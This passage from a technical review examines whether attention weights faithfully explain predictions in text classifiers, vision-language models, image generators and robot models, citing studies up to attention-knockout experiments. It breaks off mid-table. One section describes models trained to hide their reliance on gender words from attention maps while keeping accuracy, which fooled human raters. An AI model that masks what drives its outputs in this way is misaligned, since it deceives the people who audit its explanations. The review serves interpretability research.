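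The simple network did much better with the LSTM's weights than with the rival's on every task except anaemia, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But because a different network used the weights, the result can't prove that the LSTM itself relied on those words, which was the question in dispute. The trained rival can't prove that the LSTM's heat map is wrong either, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways and each heat map could be accurate for its own model.

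The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, and thought the rival attention weights obtained by training should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one true explanation. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that the model might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found. The remaining disagreement was largely about how much to require of an explanation.

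### Models trained to hide their attention

A trained rival becomes a practical problem if someone builds it on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of words that a model should appear to ignore and added a penalty to its training:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{T}m)$$

Here $\alpha$ holds the attention weights, $m$ is 1 for forbidden words and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as the forbidden words receive more attention.

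One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. An LSTM gave 50.3% of its attention to gender words and was right 96.4% of the time. After training with the penalty, it gave them 0.08% of its attention and was still right 96.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a model that never saw those words. Three graduate students looked at highlighted examples from the original and manipulated models. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, and they rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the real ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4.

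The models got round the penalty in different ways. In a task that depended entirely on pronouns, the LSTM had passed the information to neighbouring words, and it still got over 99% right after the researchers set the pronouns' remaining attention weights to zero. A model that could not pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, so that a tiny weight still had a large effect. The experiment shows that low attention to a word is poor evidence that the model ignored it. These models learned to do this only because the training rewarded it, so the experiment doesn't show that attention is misleading in this way in ordinary models.

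### Mutual information

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked the narrower question of whether the hidden states with the most attention contain the most information about the output. They grouped hidden states by attention rank across a dataset, so that one group held the top-ranked state of every text. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. To compare the rankings by attention and by mutual information, they used a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to states with high attention.

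The average agreement was 0.80 for additive attention, which computes its scores with a small network, but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the kind transformers use. An LSTM with additive attention reached 0.92. The rankings were unreliable when the weights were nearly equal. Spreading the weights further apart improved or preserved the agreement in 85 of 99 model settings.

Wen and colleagues also trained rival models by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the agreement fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They interpret this as evidence that attention is robust. It may equally mean that the encoder can move useful information to wherever the attention goes, in which case high agreement doesn't show which input words mattered. They acknowledge that their analysis connects the output to the hidden states, not to the original words. It also describes averages over a dataset, while an error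 diagnosis concerns one output.

### From classifiers to multimodal transformers

In these classifiers, everything the prediction uses passes through one weighted average, so changing the weights is a fairly complete test of that average. A deep transformer has many heads and layers, and each token also carries its own state forward, so replacing the weights of one layer might have little effect because the information also travels by another route. Transformers also mix tokens repeatedly, the condition under which attention did badly in Jain and Wallace's tests.

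Other differences favour attention as an explanation. In an LSTM, information can move between words without attention, which cannot happen in a transformer. A full written answer or a picture also constrains the weights more than a yes-or-no prediction does. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that the most open-ended of the original tasks, the CNN questions, was harder to manipulate by shuffling the weights.

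The 2019 results don't settle the matter for larger models, but similar problems do appear there. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with activation patching in a transformer trained on number theory. Attention only partly agreed with the patching results. Of the two input positions that received the most attention, one had the second-largest patching effect, but the other was not in the top ten. The position with the largest effect received almost no attention. In medical imaging, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports that the heat maps of chest X-ray classifiers passed all three of the paper's tests, while those of every vision-language model failed at least one.

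Agarwal, whose pneumonia example appeared earlier, argues that attention reflects alignment, meaning which parts of the input the model matches with each other, and not causal influence. Attention maps also have no measure of how much each type of input contributed overall. Agarwal proposes replacing one input $m$ with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, and measuring

$$\Delta f_m=|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|$$

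where $f(x)$ is the model's output and $x_{-m}$ is the input after the replacement. An explanation should give an input more importance when this change is large. Within each input, keeping only the highlighted parts should preserve the output, and removing only those parts should change it.

Agarwal's argument is sound as a warning, but it appears in a position paper whose evidence against attention comes from other work. Agarwal cites Kang and colleagues for the claim that masking a highly attended region may change nothing, but their result held for attention sinks and not for randomly chosen image tokens. Agarwal also cites Wiegreffe and Pinter as evidence against attention, but omits half of their conclusion.

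### Recent defences of attention

The most convincing recent defence accepts much of the criticism. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, agree that averaging weights over all heads is unreliable, but argue that the heads are useful once a researcher knows which ones to trust. Their method, AT2, scores each part $i$ of the input as

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

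where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to that part while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for the head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times, and fitted the scores to predict how the probability of the original answer would change. In this setting, removing a part means blocking attention to it in every layer and head.

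On new examples, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as a method that needs many fresh removals for each answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging attention across heads performed badly. In one answer about the length of a field goal, a single head attended to the three distances in the text, while the average was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as ones learned for the task. This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about causal influence, at least in the text models tested. But AT2 had to learn from interventions first, so its success doesn't justify reading an uncalibrated heat map as an explanation.

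Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, argue that an explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to a model, though they concede that attention weights do not directly determine the output. They multiply the weights by positive gradients and then use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of the tokens' own scores, so each token's Shapley value equals its own score. The result is a gradient-weighted attention map, and the Shapley step does not make it more faithful.

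For images, *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested the attention of a component trained to find relevant regions. Hiding the regions it attended to most lowered accuracy on V* Bench, a set of visual questions, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. The attention clearly found regions the model needed. But hiding the object a question asks about would lower almost any model's accuracy, so a box drawn by a person might pass the same test. The result is weaker evidence about why the model gets a particular question wrong.

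The dispute also affects some methods for running language models more efficiently. H2O and SnapKV, for example, use accumulated attention to decide which tokens to keep, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that they assume attention tracks causal importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and treat attention as a useful but partial signal that needs a causal test, which seems the best reading of the evidence.

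### Could flow, did flow, decided

Much of the dispute comes from using "explanation" for claims that need different evidence. In the chair example, someone who says that attention explains the chair's colour might mean that information about green could have reached the new picture, that it did, or that it determined that colour.

A model's architecture and masks determine where information could flow, as does the order of image and instruction in BAGEL. Softmax gives every unmasked token some weight, so a heat map adds little to what a researcher can already learn from the design.

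A high attention weight makes a transfer of information more likely, but it doesn't show that colour was transferred, because the head might have carried texture or position instead. To test whether colour was transferred, a researcher could replace the green reference with a brown one, keep everything else the same, and check which tokens' hidden states change.

Showing that information determined the output requires changing that information and observing the result, because a model can attend to information without basing its answer on it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes vision-language models that attend to the right evidence in their deep layers and still answer wrongly. Removing a single component can also hide a real effect. Kadem and Zheng note that when two components do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both has a large one. A researcher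 who blocked only the direct route from the reference to the new picture in FLUX.2 could underestimate the reference's influence, because its information also reaches the picture through the text tokens.

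## Whether attention maps distinguish right outputs from wrong ones

Attention maps could help users spot wrong answers, even without explaining them, if the maps of wrong answers usually looked different from the maps of right ones. Many people already trust an answer more when the bright area of its map is small and covers the object in question. Researchers can test whether this trust is justified by comparing the maps of outputs known to be right with the maps of outputs known to be wrong.

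### Focused and scattered attention

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, ran the most direct test, on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For each answer they averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens, which gave one map of the image per layer, and rescaled each map to sum to 1. They then measured how focused it was in two ways. One was entropy,

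$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of patch $s$. Entropy is 0 when one patch has all the weight and about 4.6 when 100 patches share it equally. The other measure was a count of bright spots. They kept the brightest patches that together held 30% of the weight, joined neighbouring ones into regions, and counted the regions beyond the first.

The 3,090 test items were 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, a test of whether models claim to see absent objects, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts. Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of spots in a map and −0.012 with the map's entropy. The 95% intervals exclude any correlation stronger than 0.05, so in this sample the sharpness of a map was almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was right.

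A trained classifier might find patterns that these two measures miss. One that used 11 features of the maps was right 52–55% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. A larger network that received the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA did better. Mann and colleagues scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

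$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\mathbb{1}(s_i>s_j)$$

Here $P$ is the set of right answers, $N$ the set of wrong ones, $s$ the score, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.83. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. These are the results for LLaVA on POPE:

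| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of bright spots | 0.501 |
| Entropy of the map | 0.504 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.541 |
| Probe on the last layer's hidden state | 0.620 |
| Network trained on the maps of all 32 layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |

Attention therefore carries some information about whether an answer is correct, but extracting it took a network trained on 18,432 numbers per answer, and a person can't extract it by looking at a heat map.

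The 0.956 needs some caution. The two probe results are hard to reconcile, because the layer that Mann and colleagues recommend for LLaVA is itself the last layer. The best probe for PaliGemma reached only 0.738. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), tested the probes on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. The probes scored between 0.745 and 0.795, and for two of the three models the plain probability of the answer did better, at 0.892.

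The attended patches may still matter despite the near-zero correlations. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They don't report a result for masking the same number of random patches, so some of the loss may come from removing nearly a third of the picture.

### Good maps with wrong answers, and the reverse

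Mann and colleagues also examined 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers on POPE by hand. In about 15% of them, the map focused tightly on the relevant object alone. In one case, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" In about 22% of right answers, the entropy was above 4.5, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 90 patches. Most of these were answers to questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", where no single region holds the answer. For a picture of three baseball players, the map had three separate bright spots, but LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92%.

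Mann and colleagues' main example is an image of a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. PaliGemma answered "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?", although its map had one focus and an entropy of only 0.321. They call this excellent attention, but a map with 90% of its weight on one patch and 10% on another would have about the same entropy. A dog usually covers more patches than that, so the focus may have been an attention sink, or a part of the dog far from the collar. The procedure doesn't remove sinks, so they could have added noise to both measures throughout the study, and removing them might reveal a stronger correlation.

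Mann and colleagues explain the near-zero average by opposite effects. A focused map may be a good sign when the question is about one object and a bad sign when it is about the whole scene. In this made-up example, all four combinations of question and map are equally common:

| Type of question | Right answers, focused map | Right answers, scattered map |
|---|---|---|
| About one object | 80% | 60% |
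| About the whole scene | 60% | 80% |
| Both together | 70% | 70% |

The correlation between focus and correctness is about 0.22 for object questions and −0.22 for scene questions, but exactly zero when the two are combined. A user who knew the question type could still learn something from the map.

There is little evidence that this happened. The hand-checked percentages don't establish it, because they don't include how often right answers to the object questions had equally focused maps. The two measures also stayed at chance on POPE alone (0.50 to 0.51 for all three models), where every question is about an object. Some cancelling could occur even there, since questions about an absent object have no correct place to focus. Separate correlations for present and absent objects would show whether it did.

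### Attention in the right place

Entropy and spot counts also don't measure *where* the focus is, so a tight map on the wrong object counts as a good one. *Seeing but Not Believing* (ICLR 2026) examined location using VisualCOT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the part of each image that contains the answer, such as one line of a document. The paper counted an image patch as evidence if it overlapped a box.

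The paper also uses AUROC, but to compare patches instead of answers. It is the chance that an evidence patch gets more attention than another patch of the same image, so a high value means that the map finds the evidence, whether or not the answer is right. The best layers were these:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers | AUROC, average of all layers | AUROC, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
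| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | seven between 35 and 58 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The researchers picked the best layers by this same score, so the last column probably makes the results look a little better than they are. They describe the evidence-finding layers as deep, but in the LLaVA models these layers are near or before the middle, and they don't include the last layer in any model. *AnswerMap* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B by comparing each layer's map with the point the model indicated in the image. Agreement was highest at layer 15 and negative at the last layer. Last-layer maps can therefore hide this evidence, just as they hid the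 effect of the prompt in Song and Yoo's example.

*Seeing but Not Believing* compared attention for right and wrong answers. In both groups, evidence patches received much more attention than other patches in the deeper layers. The paper's examples of wrong answers include a refusal to answer although the evidence was there, a partial answer, and an answer that added "nano receiver" after the model attended to the word "logitech", probably because the two often occur together in the model's training data.

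High attention to the evidence is therefore a poor sign that the answer is right, though it does count against one explanation of an error, that the model attended to the wrong part of the image. The word "seeing" in the title is stronger than these results justify. Most of these tasks involve reading text in documents, receipts and photographs, and a model can give high weight to a patch whose hidden state doesn't encode the letters clearly enough to read. But darkening the less attended parts of the image raised accuracy in all eight models tested, so the models could probably use at least some of the evidence.

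### Maps checked against edited X-rays

A box drawn by a person marks what a human reader would use, and the model may have used something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this by editing the images. They took chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around each finding, and asked six models whether there was evidence of that finding. A question stayed in the test only if it passed three checks:

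1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image-editing model removed the finding from the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editing model changed the area outside the box.

For the 1,880 cases that remained, the content of the box had a demonstrated effect on the answer, so a faithful map should highlight it. Xiong and colleagues scored 11 existing methods by the area that the highlighted region and the box share, divided by the area that either of them covers. A perfect match scores 100. These are some of the results on the three sets of X-rays:

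| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Best single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Covering small patches in turn (occlusion) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The gradient-weighted maps covered at least 99.9% of the box on every dataset but were very imprecise, so they seem to have highlighted nearly the whole X-ray. The best single head scored even lower, so a user would have done better on this measure by marking the entire image. Its low score was partly due to how the researchers turned maps into regions. They first kept only about the brightest tenth of each map. Tuning this cut-off raised the head's average score from 14.0 to 25.3, about the same as occlusion.

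MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and selects the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. It has an advantage here because it is given the anatomy in advance and the test keeps only questions on which changing the image changes the answer. But its lead suggests that a model's response to a missing region is a better guide to what the model used than its attention weights.

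The study left out wrong answers because no one can say which region a faithful map of a wrong answer should highlight. Its results still matter for telling right answers from wrong ones, because so few correct answers passed all the checks. When the models answered directly, between 1.4% and 19.9% of the questions had a correct answer that passed every check, depending on the model and dataset. Gemma-3-4B answered 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3.0% passed. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that nearly always says yes would get a high score without using the image. Some correct answers may have failed the checks for harmless reasons, such as a poor edit, or an enlarged heart that the model could judge from its size relative to the chest. Even so, when a model correctly answers "yes", a map that covers the disease is weak evidence that the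 disease led to the answer.

### Predicting failures in image generators

The best evidence for attention maps comes from image generators. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a generator fails to draw something, the map for the corresponding word is often diffuse from early on. When FLUX left the building blocks out of a picture of a child in a playroom, the map for those words at step 5 was spread thinly over the image. In a successful picture of a woman carrying bananas on her hat, each object had a compact map. Pictures with too few objects tended to have attention concentrated on one region, while pictures with too many often had several weak spots of attention.

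They trained a small neural network to predict the quality of the finished picture from the early maps, using 15,000 prompts for training and another 5,000 for testing. The measure of quality was the score from ImageReward, a model that estimates human preferences. They counted pictures above the median score as good and the rest as bad, and calculated the AUROC after different numbers of denoising steps out of 25:

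| Generator | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

By step 10, the network distinguished good pictures from bad ones about nine times out of ten, much better than anything Mann and colleagues got from attention. A plausible reason is that a generator's attention maps are much closer to its output, since the map for "bird" partly reflects where a bird is taking shape. In a vision-language model, the image is already fixed and the output is a word.

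These results may be better than they would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. Cui and colleagues chose test pictures that vary widely in quality, which makes good and bad ones easier to separate. The network may also have learned which prompts are difficult, since a prompt with many objects probably produces both more complicated maps and worse pictures. Choosing between starting noises for the same prompt avoids this second problem. When the network picked the most promising of ten noises, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.

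Even a perfect prediction would not explain the failure. The diffuse map might have caused the building blocks to go missing, or an unlucky starting noise might have caused both. The missing blocks might also have caused the diffuse map, because the queries come from the unfinished picture, and if no part of it is turning into blocks, no patch will match the word strongly. The network would predict equally well in all three cases, but sharpening the map would bring the blocks back only if the diffuse map had caused the failure.

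The prediction is also a single number for overall quality, so it doesn't identify the fault. It would probably be little use for the request "draw a chair in this color". The map for "chair" could be compact whether the chair came out green or brown, and ImageReward compares a picture with the prompt, not with a reference image. A well-drawn brown chair would probably get a high score even if the reference image were green.

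### Locating an edit

Attention maps can also show which part of a picture an editing model is about to change. In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared them with hidden states for locating this region in Qwen-Image-Edit, where the instruction, original image and edited image share one attention operation. They made three masks of the region. The first contained the image tokens with high attention to the relevant words. The second was made the same way, but after spreading those attention weights among image tokens that attend to each other. For the third, they averaged the hidden states inside and outside the attention mask, then assigned each token to the average it resembled more.

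They measured how well each mask overlapped with an outline of the object drawn by SAM 3, an automatic segmentation model. The masks from hidden states generally matched better than the attention masks throughout the denoising steps, for adding, removing and replacing objects. Attention spilled well beyond a notebook that the model was adding, and covered only the most prominent part of a house that it was removing. But the hidden-state masks started from the attention masks and were about equally good for any attention threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, so attention located the object well enough for the hidden states to turn a rough location into an outline.

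The best source also depended on the task, with the edited image's tokens better for locating an object to add and the original's better for locating one to remove. A map drawn from the wrong image could therefore look vague even though the model had located the edit correctly. The outlines can also be wrong, since SAM 3 may mark every notebook in a picture when the model has added only one. The comparison covers only location, and an edit can be in the right place but have the wrong colour.

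## Attention knockout

Cui and colleagues could predict a bad picture from its early attention maps, but they could not tell whether a diffuse map had caused the fault. Testing this requires changing the attention and checking whether the output changes. Attention knockout does this by preventing chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens while the model runs. The method comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which cut particular connections in text-only models to find where they retrieve a memorised fact.

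### Cutting a connection

The cut happens just before the softmax. Write $s_{ij}$ for the scaled score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, which determines how much token $i$ reads from token $j$. The researcher chooses a set $r$ of pairs to block and adds minus infinity to their scores:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+m_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il}+m_{il})},\qquad m_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if }(i,j)\in r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

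Attention knockout blocks attention between tokens with the same masking that language models use to hide later tokens, so every blocked pair gets a weight of exactly zero. The other weights in the row must still add up to 1, so they rise. Suppose a token gives 0.5 of its attention to a patch of a blue banana, 0.3 to the word "banana" and 0.2 to an earlier word. Blocking the patch leaves 0.3 and 0.2, which softmax rescales to 0.6 and 0.4. If the answer then changes from "blue" to "yellow", the cause could be the missing patch or the doubled weight on "banana".

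In general, blocking tokens that had a share $b$ of the attention multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-b)$, which is about 1.05 for a share of 0.05 but 10 for a share of 0.9. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax would avoid this increase, but then the token in the example would receive only half of its usual mixture, which is also unusual for the model.

After a knockout, the blocked source tokens keep their hidden states, all other tokens can still read them, and the reading token keeps what it collected in earlier layers. The researcher therefore also has to choose the layers at which to cut the connection. Cutting it at every layer tests whether the model needs it at all, and cutting it from some layer onward tests whether the information has already moved by then. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also uses windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers, because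 a token that can't read the image at layer 12 may read much the same thing at layer 11 or 13. If cutting the connection at all layers ruins the output but cutting it in any single window has little effect, the reading is probably spread over many layers. If cutting it in one narrow window ruins the output, those layers are a candidate bottleneck.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, call the resulting drop in accuracy the knockout loss:

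$$\Delta_{\text{KO}}=A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{KO}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of a run that differs only in lacking the cut, and $A_{\text{KO}}$ is the accuracy with it.

### Routes from the image to the answer

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, applied attention knockout to large vision-language models. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs. The request made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the answer. This was odd because the request was the same generic instruction for every photograph.

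They then made two cuts across all layers. To measure the damage, they had another language model list the objects in the original and altered descriptions, and scored the agreement between the lists by F1, where 0 means no overlap. Even harmless cuts scored only about 0.8, because the judge model did not always match objects consistently.

When attention from the answer tokens to the image was blocked, F1 was 0.4. The model still named the prominent objects and some of their positions, so the request tokens must have held a rough description of the image and passed it on. When attention from the request tokens to the image was blocked instead, F1 was 0 and the model no longer produced meaningful descriptions. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the request tokens hold a compressed version of the image that the model needs. The 0.4 supports this better than the 0 does, because the model may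 have failed in the second test either from missing information or because the block put the request tokens in a state that never occurred in training.

Most of the transfer from image to text seems to happen between layers 20 and 40. Scores rose steeply as the starting layer for cutting attention moved from 20 to 40, and cutting it from layer 40 onward hardly changed the descriptions.

Later knockout studies disagreed about the route. As Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the last token reads objects directly from the image, while Zhang and colleagues concluded in the same year that the question always stands in between. Salazar and colleagues tested three tasks on Qwen3-VL-4B: naming an object, saying where one object is relative to another, and saying where an object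 is in the picture. They used simple drawings of coloured shapes and natural photographs, and cut one connection at a time in all layers. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Pictures | Task | Last token can't read image | Question can't read image | Last token can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Name the object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapes | Relative position | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
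| Shapes | Position in picture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs | Name the object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Photographs | Relative position | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Photographs | Position in picture | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered accuracy, mostly on questions about positions in photographs, but blocking it from the last token never did. The gains in the table are small, and the 1.4-point gain for naming objects is two photographs out of 146.

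Knockout shows whether a model can manage without a connection, which can differ from whether it normally uses the connection. Salazar and colleagues copied hidden states between runs, a method that the next section explains. They found that the model normally names objects through the direct route from image to last token, judges relative positions through the question tokens, and judges positions in the picture through either route, depending on the kind of image. When the direct route is cut, the model falls back on the question tokens and answers just as well, so the route could look idle from the first column alone.

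Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found a similar pattern for video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B a video and two descriptions in Italian, of which one was wrong in a single detail, and checked which description the model considered more probable. There were 4,800 pairs, split evenly between spatial, causal and temporal details. Subtracting the reported losses from the normal accuracy gives these approximate percentages:

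| Model | Detail | No video | Normal | Prompt text can't read video | Answer can't read video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Spatial | 54 | 67 | 55 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Causal | 62 | 81 | 66 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Temporal | 39 | 43 | 38 | 42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Spatial | 55 | 68 | 57 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Causal | 66 | 81 | 68 | 81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Temporal | 38 | 44 | 33 | 43 |

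The column without video makes these results easier to interpret than most, because it shows how much the video contributed. For spatial and causal details, blocking the prompt text from attending to the video removed nearly all of that contribution, while blocking the answer from attending to it removed almost none. Within the prompt, the two candidate descriptions mattered much more than the instruction to choose between them. The temporal results are hard to interpret because both models did worse than chance even with no attention blocked. Testa and colleagues trace part of this to a bias against certain wordings, such as sentences with "while".

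### Relay tokens

In the table from Salazar and colleagues, blocking attention from the question to the image hurt performance on relative positions in photographs, but blocking attention from the last token to the question hardly did. If the information went from the image to the question and then to the last token, both blocks should have hurt equally. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may also pass through special tokens in the prompt, which they had not blocked, though the model could instead have switched to the direct route from the image to the last token. Relay tokens like these make it hard to isolate any single connection.

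In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) describe how relay tokens affected their experiment on why vision-language models do worse when the question comes before the image. On NaturalBench, a set of difficult visual questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of question groups entirely right with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Attention to the question from the token that produces the answer also peaked lower when the question came first, at 0.068 compared with 0.148.

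To test whether this mattered, they took 250 yes-or-no items and blocked the answer token from reading the question, the image, or a random stretch of text as long as the span under test, in all 36 layers:

| What the answer token can't read | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked (accuracy) | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| Question (change) | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image (change) | −0.096 | 0.000 |
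| Random text (change) | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The answer token depended on its connection to the question when the question came last, and on its connection to the image when the question came first.

The model still scored 0.532 because, as Abhinandan and colleagues explain, only the answer token lost access to the question. The punctuation and the words "Answer Yes or No" come between the question and the answer, and their tokens could still attend to the question in the early layers. The answer token then attended to them. The loss of 0.056 therefore measures what the direct connection adds to the relayed information, not how much the model needs the question. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since guessing gives 0.5 if yes and no are equally common. In that case, the cut removed well over half of the model's lead over guessing.

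Blocking the relay tokens too creates other problems. When the question came first, Abhinandan and colleagues extended the cut so that everything after the question lost access to the image, and accuracy fell by 0.204, to about 0.37. A model that merely lacked information should fall to about 0.5, so the much lower score suggests that the wider cut pushed the model towards wrong answers. They treat this result only as supporting evidence.

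The random-text row makes the results of the narrower cuts convincing, because otherwise the drop of 0.056 might come from blocking any span of that many tokens. The random cuts changed at most two of 250 answers, while the cut to the question reduced the number of correct answers by 14. The control is as long as the real span but probably has less attention weight, so blocking it probably raises the other weights by less. A stricter control would also match the weight that the cut removes.

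### Answers written in several steps

Most of these experiments test answers that are a single word or a fixed sentence. A model that reasons in writing has many more opportunities to read the image again. Osaka and colleagues measured when it needs to, mainly using Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In one task, the model counted the objects of a given colour in a drawing of six or seven objects.

When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image made no difference, but blocking it from the question tokens did, unless the block began after about layer 44. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image reduced accuracy. The loss was still about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 generated tokens, and it was small after 64. Photographs from TallyQA, a counting dataset, showed the same contrast. When Osaka and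 colleagues kept the instruction to reason but forced an immediate answer, the block caused no loss, so the instruction alone was not responsible.

The information the model must get from the image depends on what the text already contains. When the prompt listed every object with its colour, the cut did not hurt performance. The cut still hurt performance when the list left out the colours or when the prompt instead contained unrelated text of the same length. These two controls rule out the explanation that any extra text makes the model less sensitive to the cut.

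The visible text did not fully explain the results, however. In another experiment, the model answered a second question about a picture it had already seen, and the researchers either let the new question's tokens attend to the image or blocked them from doing so. In both conditions, they gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer and cut off the image from the next token onward. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the question had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% when it had not. Since the 64 tokens were identical, the difference must come from the model's internal states, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

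Osaka and colleagues also examined the wrong answers. At early cuts, the model often answered "0" or said that only the object from the previous question was present. They therefore interpret the loss as a particular kind of failure, not as a measure of how much information about the picture the model still had. To check that the cut wasn't simply disrupting the model, they replaced the stored image states with those of a different drawing, and the answers moved towards the count in that drawing. The replacement had this effect only before the model had written down the relevant colours.

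### Cuts that disturb the model

The clearest sign that a knockout can do more than remove information comes from robots. Shi and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. The table gives π0.5's success rate over 200 attempts, as a percentage, with each cut applied to all layers. LIBERO-10 contains the longest tasks.

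| Cut | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Actions can't read the images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
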